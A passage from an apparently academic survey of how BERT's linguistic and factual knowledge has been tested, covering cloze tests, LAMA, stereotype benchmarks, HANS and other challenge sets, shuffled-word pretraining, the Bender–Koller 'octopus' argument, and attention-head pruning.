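| Train a classifier to judge single sentences | Perfect in settings it had trained on, much weaker in some new ones |
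| Require that classifier to judge both sentences of a pair correctly | Worse when the pair differed in licensor or scope |
| Require only a higher score for the better sentence | Nearly perfect throughout |
| Cloze test | 76% to 93% right for "any" and "ever", very uneven for licensors |
| Probe the frozen vectors | Nearly perfect at detecting licensors, inconsistent on scope |

A researcher using only the third method would conclude that BERT had mastered the phenomenon, but the fifth would suggest that it had mostly learned which words belong to the relevant lists. The probe's success with licensors is also less impressive because a classifier that used GloVe vectors and ignored word order did nearly as well.

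The cloze test was the only method that involved no training on the task, but it could not test scope, because that means moving a word and the two sentences it compared had to differ in a single token. Warstadt and colleagues recommend using several methods, since an easy test can miss differences that a harder one reveals, and a model can do badly on a hard test despite having the relevant knowledge.

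### Sentences from psychology experiments

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) chose sentences from experiments on people in which two measures of expectation had disagreed. One was the word people chose for a blank when they had time to think. The other was the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, which varies with how well the word fits. The N400 was partly insensitive to information that people used in their considered answers, so a model that predicted from superficial cues seemed likely to get these sentences wrong.

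One set of passages required common sense. In one, Pablo wants to cut some lumber for shelves and asks his neighbour "if he could borrow her ___". BERT-large's five most likely words were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment", which fit the second sentence but not the need to cut lumber. Over 34 passages of this type, its first choice matched the expected word 35.3% of the time. When Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence, accuracy fell to 17.4%, so BERT did use word order. It still got some answers right after the shuffling because a single word was enough of a clue, as "touchdown" is for "football".

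BERT looked better when Ettinger compared the probabilities it gave to chosen words. In 79.4% of items, BERT-large gave the expected word, such as "lipstick", a higher probability than related but wrong words, such as "mascara". The figure fell to 58.8% when Ettinger required a difference of more than 0.01. The average difference in people's answers was about 0.74.

Another set reversed who did what to whom. People expect "served" after "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had", but not after "the restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had". BERT-large was sensitive to the reversal, giving "served" a probability 0.6 higher in the first sentence, but it still ranked "served" first in both. Across the whole set, BERT-large's top five predictions included one of the words people most expected only 37.5% of the time.

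### Facts as blanks

Researchers could test factual knowledge in the same way. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked whether a pretrained model could replace a knowledge base, a database of facts such as (Dante, born in, Florence). They wrote one template for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and left the object blank. If the model's most likely word was "Florence", they counted it as knowing the fact. The test, called LAMA, uses 41 relations from Wikidata, three from a smaller collection called Google-RE, 16 types of common-sense relation and 305 reworded questions from SQuAD.

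Every answer had to be a single token from the roughly 21,000 that all the tested models shared. The main measure was precision at one, the percentage of facts for which a model ranked the right word first. Where several answers were correct, Petroni and colleagues removed the other known answers from the ranking.

"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" compared BERT with a rule that always gives the most common answer for the relation, and with a program that extracts facts from text. The program received sentences known to state the facts in the test. A stronger version also had an "oracle" for matching names, which gave it credit for finding the right object even if it had attached that object to the wrong subject.

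| Facts | Number | Most common answer | Extraction with oracle | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 2,937 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 14.9 | 16.1 |
| Date of birth | 1,825 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Place of death | 765 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| Wikidata, one-to-one | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| Wikidata, many-to-one | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Wikidata, many-to-many | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
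| Common sense | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 15.6 | 19.2 |

Over all the Wikidata facts, BERT-large scored 32.3, against 33.8 for the extraction program with its oracle, a striking result for a model that nobody had trained to answer questions. On the SQuAD questions it scored 17.4, while DrQA, a system built to find answers in Wikipedia, scored 37.5. The Wikidata average also hides differences between types of relation. The one-to-one score comes from only two relations, one of which is "capital of", and on many-to-many relations BERT-large scored barely two points higher than the rule that always gives the same answer.

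Some of BERT's answers counted as errors in LAMA even though they were reasonable. For "Birds have ___", the expected answer was "feathers" and BERT's first choice was "wings". *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) makes the same criticism of the ranking, since birds also have legs and eyes.

### Guessing well and asking badly

Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned which names occur together without understanding the sentences that connect them. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) found that BERT seemed to use an even simpler strategy, guessing a person's native language from the sound of their name. BERT-base correctly predicted French for the French actor Jean Marais, but it predicted Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor, and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez.

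To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues first deleted every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as which company makes the Fiat Multipla. That removed 12% of the questions overall and 81% of those about manufacturers. They then asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name suggested, and deleted the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three guesses.

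| Questions | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2 | 30.6 |
| Without answers contained in the name | 22.3 | 24.6 |
| Also without revealing personal names | 20.2 | 23.0 |

The remaining questions might simply have been harder. As a control, Poerner and colleagues tested a version of BERT that received a vector learned from Wikipedia in place of each person's or thing's name. Its score fell only from 29.1 to 28.2 after the filtering. A good part of BERT-base's LAMA score therefore came from names that hinted at the answer. The filtered score still isn't a pure measure of knowledge, since BERT may have encoded some of the deleted facts even if it could also guess them from the names.

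Models could also guess correctly by giving common answers. French is the answer to more than half of the Wikidata questions about people's native languages. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out that always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0%, compared with BERT-base's 31.1%. If every distinct answer counts equally, so that French counts no more than Malayalam, the same method scores only 2.2%.

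Jiang and colleagues argued mainly that LAMA underestimates BERT, because BERT's training text may have stated a fact in different words from the template. For example, BERT correctly named Microsoft as the maker of the software library DirectX with some wordings of the prompt but not with others.

| Wording | First word | Probability of first word | Probability of "Microsoft" |
|---|---|---|---|
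| DirectX is developed by ___ | Intel | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| ___ released the DirectX | Microsoft | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| DirectX is created by ___ | Microsoft | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Jiang and colleagues collected alternative wordings from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, and made others by translating a template into German and back. They used a separate set of facts to find which wordings worked best. The best single wording for each relation raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 34.1% and BERT-large's from 32.3% to 39.4%. Combining several wordings raised BERT-base's score to 39.6%. They concluded that the score from any one wording is only a lower bound on how much factual knowledge a model contains, as Petroni and colleagues had also argued.

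A LAMA score can understate or overstate what BERT knows, because a poorly worded prompt can miss a fact that BERT has stored and a lucky guess can be counted as knowledge. A prompt's wording can also raise the score by making common answers more likely, whatever the subject. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021), Cao and colleagues attributed much of the earlier success to biased prompts that happened to fit the distribution of answers in the test.

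Adding words before a sentence could also make BERT replace a correct answer with a wrong one. After "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT-large gave "talk" a probability of 0.82 and "fly" 0.08. Kassner and Schütze also added words before many-to-one Wikidata facts that BERT-large had completed correctly. It then got 22.1% of them wrong when the added word was random, and 59.9% wrong when it was an incorrect answer that BERT had already ranked highly. With twenty neutral sentences between that incorrect answer and the fact, it still got 41.2% wrong.

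The one-to-one facts are the strongest evidence of stored knowledge. Always guessing the most common answer gets only 1.8% of them right, but BERT-large got 74.5%, so it must have stored associations between particular subjects and objects. Cloze tests can't show where in the network it stored them, which researchers later investigated with interventions.

### Paired sentences about social groups

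Others compared probabilities to look for stereotypes. In 2020 Nikita Nangia and colleagues published CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs written by crowdworkers. The two sentences in each pair are nearly identical but refer to different social groups. An invented example is "The old man could not use the computer" and "The young man could not use the computer".

Comparing "old" with "young" in the blank would partly measure which word is more common. CrowS-Pairs instead leaves the group word in place and hides each of the other words in turn. With *U* for the words that the two sentences share and *M* for the words that differ, a sentence's score is

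score = Σᵢ log P(*u*ᵢ | the rest of *U*, *M*)

If the shared words are more likely after "old" than after "young", the model counts as favouring the stereotype on that pair. A model with no overall leaning would favour the stereotype on half the pairs, while BERT-base favoured it on about 60%.

StereoSet, which Moin Nadeem and colleagues released the same year, offers three ways to complete a sentence about a group. One fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one makes no sense. The third is useful because a model that chose at random would look perfectly unbiased if the test compared only the first two.

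Both methods assume that the sentences in a pair differ only in whether they express a stereotype. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues checked the items of CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and two other benchmarks, and found that many did not meet this condition. Some items expressed no recognisable stereotype, or one whose harm was unclear. Other pairs used groups that were not comparable, or differed in more than the group, and some items had grammar and spelling errors. BERT may assign different probabilities to such sentences for reasons unrelated to prejudice.

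The audit's findings make the overall percentage hard to interpret, and averaging would make it hard to interpret even with better items. Strong leanings in opposite directions can cancel out and produce a score near 50%. A score above 50% does not show that a system built on BERT will treat people unfairly, because that depends on the task and the fine-tuning. Carefully written individual pairs can still reveal an association in the model's predictions.

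### What happened to "not"

BERT's best-known failure on a cloze test involves the word "not". Ettinger's third set, based on a 1983 experiment, has sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". She compared the probability of the subject's actual category, "bird", with that of a wrong one, "tree". Both sizes of BERT gave the true completion the higher probability in every affirmative sentence and in none of the negated ones. BERT-large's top two predictions for "A robin is not a ___" were "robin" and "bird".

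People's N400 responses in the original experiment also favoured "bird" after "not". In this respect, BERT's predictions are more like the brain's first reaction to a word than a considered judgement of whether the sentence is true.

Kassner and Schütze added negation to LAMA and found the same problem on a larger scale, though with more exceptions. The table shows BERT-large's most likely word with and without the negation.

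| Sentence | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Birds can / cannot ___ | fly (0.61) | fly (0.74) |
| A beagle is / is not a type of ___ | dog (0.90) | dog (0.82) |
| Platonism is / is not named after ___ | Plato (0.22) | Plato (0.79) |
| Lexus is / is not owned by ___ | Toyota (0.25) | Ferrari (0.37) |

Adding "not" to a statement left BERT-large's top prediction unchanged for 45% of many-to-one facts and 23% of one-to-one facts. So "not" often affected the prediction, but a changed prediction doesn't necessarily mean that BERT understood the negation.

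In Warstadt and colleagues' cloze test, BERT did especially well at recognising the grammatical rule that "not" permits "any". So BERT had learned where negation can occur and which words it permits, but still mostly failed to recognise that negation reverses a statement's truth.

The results also depended on how natural the sentences were. Ettinger added some from a later experiment that people would be more likely to say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". BERT-large gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one for all of the natural negated sentences and none of the less natural ones. Each figure rests on only about eight comparisons, and Ettinger suspects that BERT had seen more sentences like the natural ones in training.

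The rarity of negated sentences in training text does not seem to fully explain why BERT handles them badly. Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT from scratch on artificial text with equal numbers of statements like "*x* is good" and "*x* is not bad". It filled in about 90% of the blanks correctly for sentences it had seen, but only 20% for new ones that followed from the same pattern. When they fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it scored 100% on new sentences, so the network could learn this simple form of negation but had not learned it from filling in blanks.

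BERT predicts "bird" after both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". The first prediction therefore shows that BERT associates robins with birds, but not that it represents the statement as true. A failure shows only that the model did not use the relevant information for that blank in that wording, and the DirectX example shows how easily another wording can succeed.

Current assistants can explain that a robin is a bird and not a tree, and would suggest that Pablo borrow a saw, so these two failures no longer describe what language models can do. But developers train assistants to answer questions, and supervised training removed the negation failure in Kassner and Schütze's experiment. A correct answer from an assistant therefore doesn't show that predicting words teaches negation any better now than it did in 2019.

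*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) distinguishes asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical, which calls for a judgement about language, from comparing the probabilities of two sentences, which measures the model's predictions directly. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) asked models which of two sentences they were more likely to produce, presenting the options in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first could not affect the result. As its title indicates, a model's answers are not a reliable guide to its own probabilities. A fair updated version of Ettinger's test would compare the probabilities that a current model assigns to "bird" and "tree" before any training as an assistant.

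## Challenge sets, shuffled words and the dispute over understanding

BERT became famous for its scores after fine-tuning, which cloze tests do not measure. Any pattern, even an accidental one, can raise these scores if it predicts the right answers in the fine-tuning examples. If the people who wrote the examples used "not" more often in right answers than in wrong ones, the network can learn to pick answers with "not". The test examples usually come from the same writers and contain the same pattern, so a model that relies on it can score well without doing the intended task. To detect this, researchers built challenge sets, in which the pattern leads to the wrong answer or doesn't help.

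### An argument test that needed no arguments

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, became suspicious because BERT did too well. Their task gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are the unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to a conclusion. In one example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The model has to choose between these warrants:

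- Other search engines do not redirect to Google.
- All other search engines redirect to Google.

The first is correct, because the second would support the opposite claim. Seeing this requires knowing that Google is a search engine and how consumer choice relates to monopoly. The training set of only 1,210 examples did not supply such knowledge, yet the best of 20 fine-tuned BERT-large models scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. The median BERT run scored 71%, and five runs stayed close to chance.

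Niven and Kao then deleted the claims and reasons and fine-tuned BERT on the warrants alone. With no argument left to evaluate, accuracy should have been about 50%, but the best run reached 71%. One cue was the word "not". When only one warrant in a training example contained it, that warrant was correct 65% of the time. In the test set this fell to 52%, so BERT must have used other cues as well.

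Adding back the reason raised the best score to 75%, and adding back the claim instead raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the original 71% to account for the full 77%. This sum is weak evidence because each figure is the best of a separate set of runs. In the median run, adding the reason lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 57.4%.

Their adversarial test is much more convincing. They added a copy of every example with the claim negated, so that "Google is a harmful monopoly" now needs the second warrant. A model that uses only the warrants will make the same choice both times and be right exactly once. After training on the original examples, BERT scored 53% at best on this test and 50% on average.

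Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That describes these fine-tuned models fairly, but it does not show what BERT could learn from better examples. Training on negated examples raised accuracy above chance, but Niven and Kao attribute the gain to further cues in the combinations of claims and warrants.

### Three shortcuts in judging what follows

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started from specific shortcuts that a model might learn. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, and it scored 84% on the usual test. They then tested it on HANS, a challenge set of 30,000 pairs built from templates, for three shortcuts:

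- Lexical overlap: assume that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the first sentence.
- Subsequence: assume that any unbroken string of words from the first sentence follows.
- Constituent: assume that any complete phrase or clause in the first sentence follows.

The shortcut gives the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Guessing would score 50% on either half.

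| Shortcut | Pair where it gives the wrong answer | BERT when the shortcut is right | BERT when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

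The six figures average 55%, which is close to what guessing would give, but the split between them shows that BERT answered "follows" nearly every time. When the only difference between two sentences was that the subject and object were swapped, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT got every pair wrong. These figures come from one fine-tuned model, and HANS scores can vary considerably between training runs.

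HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well on both halves of the dataset, so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

Training on MNLI did little to discourage these shortcuts. The training set has 2,158 pairs that fit the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so the shortcut is right 89% of the time where it applies. But these pairs make up only 0.6% of the training set, so HANS shows how BERT treats this type of pair but cannot by itself explain the 84% score on MNLI.

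McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. In Goldberg's cloze tests, BERT had matched verbs to their subjects across intervening nouns, so it probably had the grammatical information it needed. To test whether BERT could learn to use it, McCoy's team added 30,000 examples built from the HANS templates to the training set. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

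BERT may have memorised the templates, so they also withheld some types of sentence from the added examples. BERT scored 93% on one withheld type, where the noun before the verb belongs to a relative clause and is not the subject. It scored 0% on withheld passives whose second sentence did follow, probably because the second sentence did not follow in any of the passives in the added data. On another group's sentences comparing two things, the additions raised accuracy on the misleading cases from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT had learned something more general than the templates but much narrower than the rule that word order matters.

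### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

If a fine-tuned model can ignore who saw whom and still score 84%, it may not need to have learned word order. Sinha, Jia and colleagues tested this in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) by pretraining RoBERTa-base, a variant of BERT, on books and Wikipedia with the words in each sentence shuffled so that none stayed in its original place. They then fine-tuned the models on normal text.

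The table gives accuracy on MNLI, on judging film reviews, and on PAWS, where swapping two words can decide whether one sentence paraphrases another.

| Pretraining | MNLI | Film reviews | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 86.1 | 93.8 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled, with some four-word strings intact | 83.8 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled word by word | 82.6 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| Words drawn at random by frequency | 71.9 | 83.2 | 58.6 |
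| Normal sentences, no position vectors | 63.4 | 83.2 | 57.2 |
| None | 65.7 | 82.0 | 56.6 |

Pretraining on sentences shuffled word by word lowered scores by an average of only 3.3 points across PAWS and the GLUE tasks scored by accuracy. On MNLI, normal pretraining raised an untrained network's score by 20 points, and shuffled pretraining raised it by 17. A shuffled sentence still shows which words occur together, and Sinha and colleagues conclude that this information explains most of the benefit of pretraining.

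Tenney and colleagues had argued that BERT learned the kinds of grammatical and semantic abstraction that a classical NLP pipeline uses, and many readers took this as an explanation of BERT's success. But pretraining on shuffled words lowered benchmark scores much less than it should have if those scores depended on learning syntax from normal sentences. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore poor evidence of syntactic knowledge. Normally trained models may still have learned syntax but had little use for it in these tasks.

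Other tests by Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is what happened:

| Test | Normal | Shuffled | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing probe | 80.4 | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| Probe for number of the subject | 85.1 | 83.5 | 71.3 |
| Probe for disturbed word order | 81.8 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| Cloze test of agreement, Wikipedia sentences | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| Cloze test of grammar, artificial pairs | 88.1 | 70.7 | 50.1 |

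Normal pretraining made a large difference on these two cloze tests, so the model learned grammar from normal text that it could not learn from shuffled text. On a third cloze test, with nonsense sentences, the results varied too much between runs to show a difference. The probe results are more awkward for BERTology, because a parsing probe scored 74.2 on vectors from a model pretrained on random words, where there was no syntax to learn. Much of that score must come from the probe's own training or from the identity of the words. The probe for whether the subject is singular or plural, one of those Jawahar and colleagues used to describe BERT's layers, scored almost the same after normal and shuffled pretraining.

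### What survives the shuffling

The models may also have learned some word order from the shuffled data, which was supposed to contain none. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned on normal sentences. When they shuffled those too, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks, so the models had been learning to use word order during fine-tuning.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found traces of order in the shuffled pretraining text as well. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces, so the pieces of a word like "flightless" stayed together in order. A model could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions are related.

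Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs when shuffled. If every word must move, "dogs chase cats" can become only "chase cats dogs" or "cats dogs chase". The first keeps "chase cats" and the second keeps "dogs chase".

A weaker trace of word order survives even when the words are shuffled after being split into subwords. Some words are more common in short sentences, so they rarely occur in, say, thirtieth place. A position therefore gives some information about which words to expect. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this by training small models on random words. The position vectors showed a pattern when short and long sentences had different word frequency distributions, but not when all the words came from a single distribution.

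They also trained a probe to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, the probe was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the shuffled one and 50% for the one without position vectors. This is weaker evidence about pretraining, because even an untrained network could pass its position vectors on to the probe.

Their choice of harder benchmarks matters more. Shuffled pretraining lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points on tasks that depend more on context. In one of these, WinoGrande, the model must decide whom "he" refers to in sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". The names don't help, so the model has to use who explained the theory to whom. The normal model scored 62.9% and the one pretrained on shuffled text scored 55.7%, where guessing would score 50%. WinoGrande was also filtered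 to remove examples that models could solve from simple cues. Ravishankar and colleagues note that if models solve MNLI by lexical overlap, as HANS suggests, shuffling should make little difference there.

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, explain why word order so often seems unnecessary. Anyone who sees the words "chef", "chopped" and "onion" can guess who did the chopping. The researchers trained probes to tell subjects from objects in normal sentences, then tested them on sentences with the two swapped, such as "The onion chopped the chef". In BERT's higher layers, the probes usually recognised the onion as the subject. A noun's role was readable from the start of the network if it was the usual one, but an unexpected role became readable only gradually over the first half.

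They then scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places. The probes' accuracy fell to about chance on nouns in unexpected roles, so approximate word order was not enough to identify those roles. BERT encodes word order precisely enough to override the roles that word meanings suggest, but a benchmark made mostly of ordinary sentences will rarely show this.

### The octopus

On one influential view, a model could pass all of these tests and still understand nothing. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that no system trained only to predict text can learn what the text means. The paper won an award at the field's main conference. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a blog post on the debate, the argument grew out of a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

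Bender and Koller use "form" to mean any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey, written *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*. A pair (*e*, *i*) in *M* might join the words "Open the window!" to the speaker's wish that a particular window be open. They define understanding as the process of getting from *e* to *i*.

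In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages. A accepts the reply, but only because she supplies its meaning herself. When a bear attacks and A asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what sticks or bears are.

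As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only expressions.
3. A learner cannot work out a relation when it has access to only one side of it.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Bender and Koller use the octopus to make the third premise convincing. They also cite research showing that children learn words by attending to the same things as an adult and do not pick up a language from television alone. This research shows how children learn, but a different kind of learner with billions of words of text might not have the same limits.

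Bender and Koller cite Niven and Kao's results and HANS as warnings against overestimating BERT, but those experiments do not test their argument, which explicitly excludes systems trained on labelled tasks. A label such as "follows" gives the model information about how two sentences are related, so the training data contains more than form. Bender and Koller accept that a model fine-tuned on such data might learn some aspects of meaning.

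### The strongest replies

One reply is that ordinary text contains more than form. Bender and Koller consider a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub and argue that it could not learn to run a program, because it never sees what programs do. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if a developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Prose also contains questions with answers and descriptions of what people did next. If such material counts as partial grounding, the second premise is false of most training text. Otherwise, Bender and Koller need to explain why a capable learner could not use it.

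The third premise is also open to challenge. Bender and Koller imagine a model that trains on text and on unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and say it could not answer questions about a picture. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) reports that language models and vision models develop similar geometries. If "dog" lies close to "wolf" and far from "lorry" in both, matching the two arrangements could reveal which word goes with which kind of picture. The study concludes that the thought experiment is misleading and that some reference to the world emerges from text alone. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that text vectors can be mapped onto visual ones accurately enough to retrieve the right visual concept.

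These results make it harder to claim that text contains no information about how words relate to things, but they do not show that the octopus could find the connection unaided. If researchers need correctly labelled pairs to find the mapping, the labels supply part of what Bender and Koller say text lacks.

Philosophers have asked whether a representation needs a direct connection to the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus thought experiment is most persuasive if only causal or informational links can give a representation its content. Shared structure might also provide content. A map can represent a city because its lines are arranged like the streets, and word vectors might represent things in a similar way. But one structure can match several things, so a defender of this view has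 to explain why the vector for "coconut" represents coconuts and not something else with similar relations.

Other critics reject the first premise, or at least its definition of meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not others. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's reference and its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently. A model without access to Venus might still learn that difference from how people use the two phrases, so its vectors could carry sense. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects to treating "understanding" as one thing and holds that a language model could in principle master language much as a person does.

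### Where experiments can help

Besides their claim about meaning, Bender and Koller predict that any system trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test, because people constantly talk about new things and the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a learner without access to meaning can only memorise. BERT's partial success on sentence types withheld from its HANS training suggests that networks can do more than memorise, though much less reliably than a person.

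When Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 for help with the bear, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give usable advice, but that does not refute the prediction about models trained only on text, because developers also train assistants on human judgements and often on images. A fair test would ask a model trained only on text about devices that its training text did not describe. Researchers can also measure how many labelled examples it takes to connect a model's words to pictures.

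No such result would settle whether the model understands. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any example translations. They acknowledge that high accuracy from such programs would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. By that reasoning, success on a task no longer counts against their claim about meaning. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) makes a similar point, that systems limited to form lack understanding under this definition whatever they do.

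Probes of the swapped sentences can establish that BERT represents the onion as the subject of "chopped", but whether BERT understands the sentence depends on how understanding is defined. Bender and Koller could accept the probing result, since they allow that a model might learn even "deep syntax" from form. They would still deny that BERT had learned what the sentence means, because nothing in its training connected the word "onion" to onions.

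## Pruning, erasure and intervention: testing what BERT uses

Papadimitriou and colleagues' probes could detect that the onion was the subject of "chopped", but BERT might predict words just as well without that information. Ravichander and colleagues had already trained networks whose vectors encoded a verb's tense even though tense was useless for the task. Similarly, an attention head can follow direct objects even if the rest of the network doesn't use that pattern. All this evidence is correlational, so it can't show whether BERT uses the information.

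From 2019, researchers tested what BERT relies on by switching off attention heads, erasing properties from vectors, altering single neurons and copying internal values from the model's run on one sentence into its run on another. These changes can also damage things the researchers did not mean to alter, so the results must be interpreted with almost as much care as a probe's accuracy.

### Switching off heads

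Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's output by a mask, ξ, which is normally 1, and set it to 0 to switch the head off. They tested a large English-to-French translation Transformer with 16 heads per layer, and a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI, the same inference task that McCoy and colleagues used. They did not retrain either model after switching heads off.

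Only 8 of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and for half of those, removal improved the translations. In BERT, Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in one layer at a time. The largest loss was 0.96%, and none was significant. But when they did the same to the last layer that connects the translation to the source sentence, the translation model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell by 13.6 points from 36.

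Removing heads one at a time can hide how much a model needs them. If two heads carry the same information, removing either does no harm, but removing both may be disastrous. Michel and colleagues therefore also removed heads from the whole network cumulatively. They could not try every combination, so they ranked the heads by an importance score:

*I*ₕ = average over examples *x* of |∂*L*(*x*) / ∂ξₕ|

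Here *L*(*x*) is the model's error on example *x*, and the derivative is the rate at which that error changes as the mask changes. Suppose the derivative is 0.3 on one example and −0.3 on another. The average would be 0, as if the head had no effect, but the average of the absolute values is 0.3.

They removed the least important heads first and could cut about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's (about 58 of 144) with no noticeable loss. Removing more made performance drop sharply. BERT therefore still needed most of its heads for this task, even though removing almost any single head did little harm.

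*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* reports that disabling heads can even improve BERT's scores. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a head by making it give every token the same weight, rather than by setting its output to zero, so it still passed on information but no longer weighted some tokens more than others. The largest gain from disabling one head was 1.2 points, on a paraphrase task. The largest gain overall, 3.2 points, came from disabling all twelve heads in the first layer on RTE, a small inference dataset. RTE's validation set has only 277 examples, so that gain is about nine more correct answers, and it comes from the best of twelve layers. On MNLI and another large task, disabling a layer could lower the score by up to 0.2 points. The results are better evidence that some heads are unnecessary than that some are harmful.

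The same study found two heads that did matter for both RTE and a task of rating how similar two sentences are. Kovaleva and colleagues found that these heads gave large attention weights to words the two sentences shared. That would fit the lexical overlap shortcut that HANS exposes in models fine-tuned on MNLI.

### Are the surviving heads the interpretable ones?

If a pruned network keeps the heads that follow grammar, pruning would be good evidence that the network uses them. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found something close to this in translation models with 48 encoder heads. They did not test BERT. They first identified heads that looked at a neighbouring word, heads that followed a grammatical relation such as verb and object, and a head in the first layer that looked at the rarest words in the sentence. They then gave every encoder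 head a gate *g* and continued training with a penalty for open gates:

total loss = translation error + λ Σᵢ P(*g*ᵢ ≠ 0)

The sum is the expected number of heads still in use, and a larger λ prunes more heads. Voita and colleagues fixed the decoder, which produces the translation, so that it could not compensate for the pruned heads.

On a standard English-Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the translation score by only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25. The heads with recognisable functions were removed last, and a subtitle model with 17 heads still had all of these functions. But the encoder kept training as it lost heads, and some functions moved to other heads. Heads that had attended to neighbouring words, for example, began to track grammatical relations as well. The experiment therefore shows that ten heads are enough for an encoder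 that has adapted to having ten, but it is weaker evidence about what the original encoder relied on.

The results for BERT were less tidy. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base on nine GLUE tasks, five times each, starting every run with different random weights in the output layer. They then used Michel and colleagues' score to prune heads and fully connected networks as long as the model kept at least 90% of its full performance.

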